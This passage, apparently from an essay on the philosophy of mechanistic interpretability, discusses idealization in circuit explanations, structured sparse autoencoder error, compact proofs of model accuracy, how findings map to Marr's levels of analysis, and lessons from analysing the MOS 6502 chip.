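Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, illustrates the worry about observers with a mind-reader who knows German. Goedecke can't recognize German verbs, but the mind-reader could find a pattern for them in Goedecke's brain by combining the brain's responses to different groups of letters. The knowledge of German would come from the mind-reader. A powerful alignment map can likewise find an algorithm's variables in a random network. According to a summary by the website Geometry Matters, Millhouse extends his preference for simple mappings to patterns. He thinks a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex an interpretation it needs.

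Parts of the same finding can also differ in how much they depend on the observer. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that independently trained sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same model, but that the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. A claim about the subspace is therefore safer than a claim about one of its features.

### Kinds of idealization

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg sorted idealizations by why scientists use them. In Galilean idealization, they distort a system to make a problem manageable and hope to remove the distortion later. In minimalist idealization, they include only the causes that matter most and see no need to add the rest. In multiple-models idealization, they keep several conflicting models because each serves a different purpose.

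Circuits can be idealizations of any of these kinds. Attribution graphs leave out why the model attends to particular words, but researchers would like to add this, so the omission is Galilean. If someone wanted only the main cause of an answer and permanently left out the backup heads in GPT-2 small, that omission would be minimalist. Keeping both a short and a long list of features for the same layer would be multiple-models idealization.

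John Norton makes a different distinction in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012). For Norton, an approximation is an inexact description of the actual system, while an idealization is another system, real or imaginary, whose properties describe the actual one inexactly. If we drop a stone, the statement "it falls at 20 metres per second after two seconds" is an approximation, while a stone falling in a vacuum is an idealization.

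On this definition, "GPT-2 small outputs the name that occurs once" is an approximation. The network that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit is an idealization, because it is a second network that they can run. It can have properties that the full model lacks, so a circuit can favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. Norton's distinction is useful because it helps researchers avoid treating the ablated network's behaviour as the model's.

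Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists often keep idealizations permanently, even when they could remove them. Population geneticists, for example, may treat a population as infinite to leave out chance. This helps reveal a causal pattern that many populations share. A complete account of GPT-2 small could likewise hide what its circuit has in common with circuits in other models.

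These accounts lead to different expectations. If an omission is Galilean, better tools should gradually remove the error. If it is minimalist, restoring the missing components should improve the fit without changing the explanation. Potochnik's view doesn't require the error to shrink, as long as the causal pattern holds in the cases of interest. Someone who thinks the circuit is the whole pattern should expect the leftover error to have no short description of its own.

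### Noise or missing structure?

Apart from rounding, the same input always produces the same difference between a network's output and a circuit's, so these differences aren't random. Calling them "noise" can therefore only mean that we can't describe them much more briefly than by listing them.

Networks that do modular addition by the Pizza method turned out to have structure in what looked like noise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* compared the logits of one such network with two formulas. The Pizza formula explained 86% of their variance, but the Clock formula explained 98%. The reason is that most neurons respond strongly to one frequency and weakly to twice that frequency. The weak responses add a term proportional to

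−cos(A − B) · cos(A + B − C),

where A and B are the angles of the inputs and C is the angle of a candidate answer. The factor −cos(A − B) is largest when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle, which is where the Pizza's own scores vanish. Suppose this term has a quarter of the Pizza term's weight. The factor that multiplies cos(A + B − C) is then:

| Angle between inputs | 0° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
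|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza alone | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| With the extra term | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The factor varies less, so the output is closer to a Clock's, which has no such factor. Dismissing the weak responses as noise would miss that they compensate for the Pizza algorithm's main weakness. Jones could still use the Pizza formula, but Brown's pattern explains more.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the part of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They tested whether a linear function of the activations can predict this error. Suppose an autoencoder has no feature for the second entry of a vector. It reconstructs (3, 4) as (3, 0) and (1, 2) as (1, 0), leaving errors of (0, 4) and (0, 2). The linear rule "keep only the second entry" predicts both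 errors. If the autoencoder instead rounded every entry to a whole number, the activations would still determine the error, but no linear rule would predict it well.

A substantial part of the autoencoders' error is systematic. Linear functions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder, and predicted the size of the errors even better. Larger and smaller autoencoders also mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

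In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error, which linear functions couldn't predict, was about as large for small autoencoders as for much larger ones, as long as they used the same number of features at a time. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part did worse and found less interpretable features. Replacing the activations with imperfect reconstructions harmed the model's predictions, and both parts contributed roughly in proportion to their size. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part doesn't consist mainly of features that a larger autoencoder would find. If so, making autoencoders bigger won't remove it. But it has some structure, because the outputs of autoencoders on earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of it.

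A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features are right. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that autoencoders tend to shrink features that overlap heavily with others, and sometimes lose them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types on artificial data with 3,200 known features. All four reconstructed the data well. In the simplest setting, one recovered nearly all the features, but the other three recovered almost none (one found only 3). When some features were much more common than others, the best type recovered only 43%, mostly the common ones. In Ladyman and Ross's terms, reconstructing familiar data well isn't enough to show that the features are real patterns. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) adds that errors are often larger on inputs unlike the training data.

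Average errors can also hide bad cases, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated upper limits on the error throughout a region of activations around a text, including versions of the text with synonyms. In an early layer of GPT-2, the limit was typically below 1 for each entry of the vector, about as much as synonyms change the model's own activations. The limit was much higher in later layers. The largest errors they found also grew, so the increase was not only due to cautious calculation. Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 to keep the limit low reduced it by about 90% and also shortened the description, since the autoencoder used 81% fewer features at a time. Much of the possible error had therefore come from how the autoencoder was trained.

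### How short can a proof be?

If a mechanistic explanation compresses a network, it should reduce the computation needed to prove that the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The most obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

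The networks use one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the inputs are 10, 40, 39 and 3, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention and the 39 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 40.

Gross and colleagues first used this understanding to prove that they only needed to check simplified inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. To save more work, they used the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. Wherever they skipped a calculation, they assumed the worst possible result. This resembles an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful possible values instead of their averages.

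| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention works | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' true accuracy is the same in each row. The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Jones and Brown face the same trade-off between effort and accuracy, but here we can measure both. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was also better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

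An explanation with a weak guarantee hasn't necessarily missed something important. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The small errors don't build up in practice, but proving this seemed to require multiplying out the matrices. The researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small, which would make the errors noise in the strict sense.

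*Modular addition without black-boxes* has the same difficulty. Its account of how neurons approximate an integral guarantees a relative error of at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, but the actual error is 3% to 5%. The guarantee is still informative, and a computer can calculate it without trying every input.

In other cases, a failed proof did lead researchers to missing structure. Wu and colleagues got good guarantees for only about half of their 100 networks for combining shuffles. When they examined the failures, they found that 45 networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways, such as lacking neurons that it requires. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. They also repeated earlier intervention experiments on a network that couldn't be using the coset method, and the results still suggested that it was. A successful proof is thus stronger evidence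 for an explanation than those interventions were.

So far these proofs don't work for whole language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tried to build one for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. It used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with a single list of features. The limit on the error grows from layer to layer:

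limit after this layer = K × limit after the previous layer + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.1, the limit exceeds 100 after ten layers. The guarantee was useless for the whole model, though not within a single MLP layer.

Some of the new error comes from interactions between features. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, ReLU gives 1, but applying ReLU to each separately and adding the results gives 3. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, a crosscoder trained to avoid such overlaps retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Part of the error therefore came from structure that a list of separate features can't capture.

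In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) take a more local approach, searching for circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs. This fits Norton's advice to be clear about what we are describing, because the guarantee specifies the inputs for which the circuit can stand in for the model.

### Can a circuit be both?

Dennett thought that a pattern can be real even when we describe it with an idealized model. He said that idealized models, such as Newtonian mechanics, give up some accuracy to make calculation easier. The pattern is in the data, and the idealization is a way of describing it. The three-step procedure for Mary and John is an idealization because it is false of some sentences, and it captures a real pattern because it still predicts most of the others from very little information.

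A description can also capture a real pattern without idealizing, or idealize without capturing one. If we add a complete list of exceptions to the procedure, we describe the same pattern without idealizing. A circuit that a search fitted to a handful of texts may be a deliberate simplification without being a real pattern, if it predicts nothing about other texts.

The readings do conflict when someone claims that a circuit is the whole pattern. That claim was wrong for the Pizza formula, and the predictable errors of sparse autoencoders suggest that it is wrong for many descriptions of language models too. It may be right for the networks that find the largest number, where the matrix errors are harmless. Researchers can test the claim in each case by looking for a short description of the error and checking whether that description also works on new inputs.

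## Do mechanistic findings state algorithms or summarize implementation?

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A successful finding under this definition is an algorithm. But researchers who sort the findings by Marr's levels disagree about which level the findings belong to, and some put most circuits at the implementation level.

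### Four ways to sort the same findings

Davies and Khakzar count circuits as algorithms. They think Marr's levels apply only trivially to an uninterpreted network, so they focus on what interpretation adds. They distinguish "semantic interpretation", which finds out what a model represents, from "algorithmic interpretation", which finds out what the model does with those representations. Sparse autoencoders are semantic and circuits are algorithmic, so both belong to Marr's middle level, which covers representation and algorithm.

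One of their examples is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it helps the model predict "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" earlier.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) put research on induction heads at the implementation level, along with most other work that assigns functions to particular components. They place sparse autoencoders and studies of modular arithmetic in small networks at the algorithmic level. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders all at the implementation level. Their algorithmic level covers what researchers can infer from a model's behaviour, such as its typical errors or its similarity ratings for colours.

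In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) add a fourth level of analysis between the algorithm and its implementation. This level covers "primitives", the basic operations that make up a trained model's algorithms.

| Finding | Davies and Khakzar | He and colleagues | Vilas and colleagues | Ku and colleagues |
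|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for indirect objects | Algorithm | Implementation | Algorithm and implementation | Implementation |
| Induction heads | Algorithm | Implementation | Primitive | Implementation |
| Features from sparse autoencoders | Representation | Algorithmic level | Not discussed | Implementation |

The disagreement is clearest over the finding that models recall facts by adding up evidence from several sources. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is". "France" gives 3 points each to Paris and Lyon, "capital" gives 2 each to Paris and Rome, and the two words together give Paris 1 more, so Paris wins with 6. Vilas and colleagues write this procedure out in pseudocode as their example of an algorithm. Ku and colleagues discuss the same finding under implementation, although they too call it an algorithm there.

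These papers disagree partly because they classify findings by different criteria. Ku and colleagues mostly classify by method, so they count whatever researchers learn by looking inside the model as implementation. That makes sense for psychologists, who usually have to infer a person's mental procedure from behaviour. It works less well for a network, because researchers may find a procedure by looking inside it.

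It seems better to classify individual claims, rather than whole papers or methods, as being about the algorithm or the implementation. An example from He and colleagues is a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The claim that the model finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb form is algorithmic, while the claim that certain neurons encode whether the subject is singular is about implementation. One study can make both claims. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates whether a component causes a behaviour, which patching can answer, from what algorithm connects the input to the behaviour.

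Using a particular formalism doesn't commit anyone to one of Marr's levels either, as *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out. Researchers also don't have to describe a mechanism as a circuit. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that grouped a recurrent network's activations into a few states and described the network by how it moves between those states as it reads each symbol.

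### Is there a clear line?

Ku and colleagues suggest that algorithm and implementation are not clearly separate in neural networks, so an explanation of how a network works may include parts of both. The distinction may also be weaker in artificial networks than in brains, according to He and colleagues. Biological systems can carry out the same algorithm in many ways, while an artificial neuron only computes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it.

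In some networks, such as the two-neuron layer that takes the maximum of two numbers, the procedure is practically the same as the matrix arithmetic. But the compiled sorting network, whose neurons are just as simple, has a clear counting step that other weights could carry out differently. The line between algorithm and implementation may therefore be hard to find in a trained network even if it exists.

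The line between a network's task and its algorithm can also depend on the question being asked. Some image classifiers recognize objects mainly by texture. He et al. note that we could describe such a classifier's task as recognizing objects and its algorithm as looking for textures. We could also describe the task as recognizing objects by texture, in which case the algorithm would be how the network compares textures. They think either description can be reasonable.

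### Four tests for an algorithmic claim

Once we have chosen a task, four tests can help decide whether a claim about a network states an algorithm:

- It names intermediate quantities by what they represent, not just by where they are.
- Someone could write a working program from the description alone, without the weights.
- It also holds in networks with other weights.
- It predicts what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tested.

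A list of important attention heads does badly on all four. Suppose researchers report only which 26 heads GPT-2 small needs to complete "John gave a drink to". The list doesn't include what any head computes, so nobody could write a program from it. If an engineer reordered the heads within each layer and adjusted the other weights to match, the model would work exactly as before, but the list would be wrong. The list also doesn't predict which name the model will choose if the text mentions Mary twice.

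Vilas and colleagues warn that such lists can create a false sense of understanding. They cite a study of a GPT model in which finding the layers that carry a fact didn't reliably show where to edit the model to change that fact. Davies and Khakzar add that removing a random set of components sometimes has a similar effect to removing a carefully chosen circuit.

A labelled circuit comes closer to stating an algorithm. The labels for the same 26 heads include "the repeated name" and "its position", and a programmer could write the proposed three-step procedure in a few lines, although the program would need its own way to recognize names. The description would still hold if the heads were reordered, but it may not apply to other models, since GPT-2 and Pythia seem to use different circuits for this task. Its prediction for texts that mention Mary twice is only partly right.

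The rule "represent the numbers as angles and add them" looks most like an algorithm. It names its intermediate quantities, and anyone can program it for any modulus without having seen a network. It also predicts that the answer's score won't depend on how far apart the two inputs are. But many networks seem to average points instead. Being able to program the rule shows that it is an algorithm, but to find out whether a particular network follows it, researchers need to test predictions that could turn out false.

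An algorithm that only one network uses is still an algorithm, so a description doesn't have to pass the test with other weights in every network. It should at least still hold after changes that make no difference to how the network works, such as swapping neurons. If it also holds in networks trained separately, it is more likely to describe something general. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that induction heads recur across models and sizes, which suggests that they perform stable algorithmic functions. Shared architectures and similar training texts may also explain part of this recurrence.

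Researchers have tried to rebuild at least one circuit from what they had learned about it. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) discusses work by Chris Olah and colleagues on a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit has about 50,000 weights in five early layers. Olah's team concluded that simple edge detectors feed into line detectors, and that lines and rough curves then combine into cleaner curves. One of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this design, and it responded to the same images much as the original did.

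The team also tested whether the neurons detect particular curved objects rather than curves in general. When they showed the neurons artificial curves, fill and colour made no difference, which counts against the first possibility. This is strong evidence that the team had found an algorithm, but it would be stronger if someone who had never studied the circuit had rebuilt it from the written description.

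### Donkey Kong transistors

Interpretability methods are hard to judge by their results on a trained network because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying common neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then, for example, adds two stored numbers and saves the result. Its arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their experiments would lead to an account like this.

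They had the chip start three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, disabling any of another 200 stopped two, and disabling any of another 186 stopped only one. No transistor is specific to a game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Each transistor does a simple job, such as part of an addition, and a game fails to start if it needs the job that the disabled transistor did.

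Their other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, although their function wasn't directly related to brightness. A statistical test for which parts of the chip influence each other found some of the connections but missed others. When the researchers summarized the activity of all the transistors with six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are part of how the chip works, but they don't explain how it processes information.

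Interpretability researchers use similar methods. They ablate components instead of disabling transistors, and they name neurons by the inputs that activate them. The chip experiment suggests that an ablation result can be accurate and repeatable and still give the wrong idea of what a component does. Complete access to a system isn't enough to understand it either, since Jonas and Kording could record and change anything in the simulation. A failed search also doesn't prove that there was no algorithm to find, because the chip had adders all along.

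Some of the problems with analyzing the chip are less serious for networks. Jonas and Kording thought their ablations would have been more useful if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. Circuit researchers get closer to this by comparing texts that differ only in what the task depends on. They can also use interchange interventions, which Jonas and Kording didn't try. Each part of a transformer runs at a fixed stage of the forward pass, whereas a processor reuses the same adder for unrelated purposes.

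In other respects, networks are harder to study than processors. Backup components can hide another component's importance, as in GPT-2 small. Researchers also often don't know what to look for. Jonas and Kording point out that knowing processors contain adders would have helped, but a trained network may not contain such clearly defined parts. In 2024, Davies and Khakzar wrote that every circuit they knew of in a real language model had required researchers to specify the whole algorithm in advance. Attribution graphs have since made this less necessary, because researchers can draw one without a hypothesis, but they still have to recognize a procedure in it.

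Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on machines that people already understand. Interpretability researchers can do this with compiled transformers, because they know which program each one runs. For such tests, Vilas and colleagues suggest asking how likely the method would be to reveal that the proposed mechanism was absent.

### Explaining a mechanism without choosing a level

Biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood by describing its parts, what each part does and how they work together. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should explain neural networks in the same way. The parts can be circuits that formed during training, as well as the neurons and layers that engineers defined, and researchers can divide a circuit into smaller parts. Kästner and Crook don't discuss Marr's levels, but their account suggests that a good description of a mechanism can explain a network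 without belonging to either the algorithmic or the implementation level.

One of their examples supports this. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, could mistake an apple for a phone if someone put a "phone" label on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. This finding explains the mistake and predicts that other written labels will cause similar ones. It explains much more than a list of neurons would, though it isn't a procedure that anyone could program.

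Kästner and Crook are also fairly optimistic, partly because researchers can run any experiment they like on a network. Jonas and Kording could do the same with their chip and still failed to explain it, but they applied each method separately. Kästner and Crook argue that separate methods rarely produce an explanation. Researchers have to combine them, form hypotheses and rule out alternatives, as Olah's team did with the curve detectors. The failure with the chip is therefore weaker evidence against this approach than it first seems.

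An explanation can be good even if nobody assigns it to one of Marr's levels, but many descriptions of mechanisms make claims about both the algorithm and its implementation. "Lines and rough curves combine into cleaner curves" is true of InceptionV1 and of the copy a researcher built by hand, and it could be true of a network that does this in later layers. "The circuit is in the first five layers of InceptionV1" is true only of that network. Someone who wants to disable the curve detectors needs to know where they are, but predicting how they will respond to a new image requires knowing what they do.
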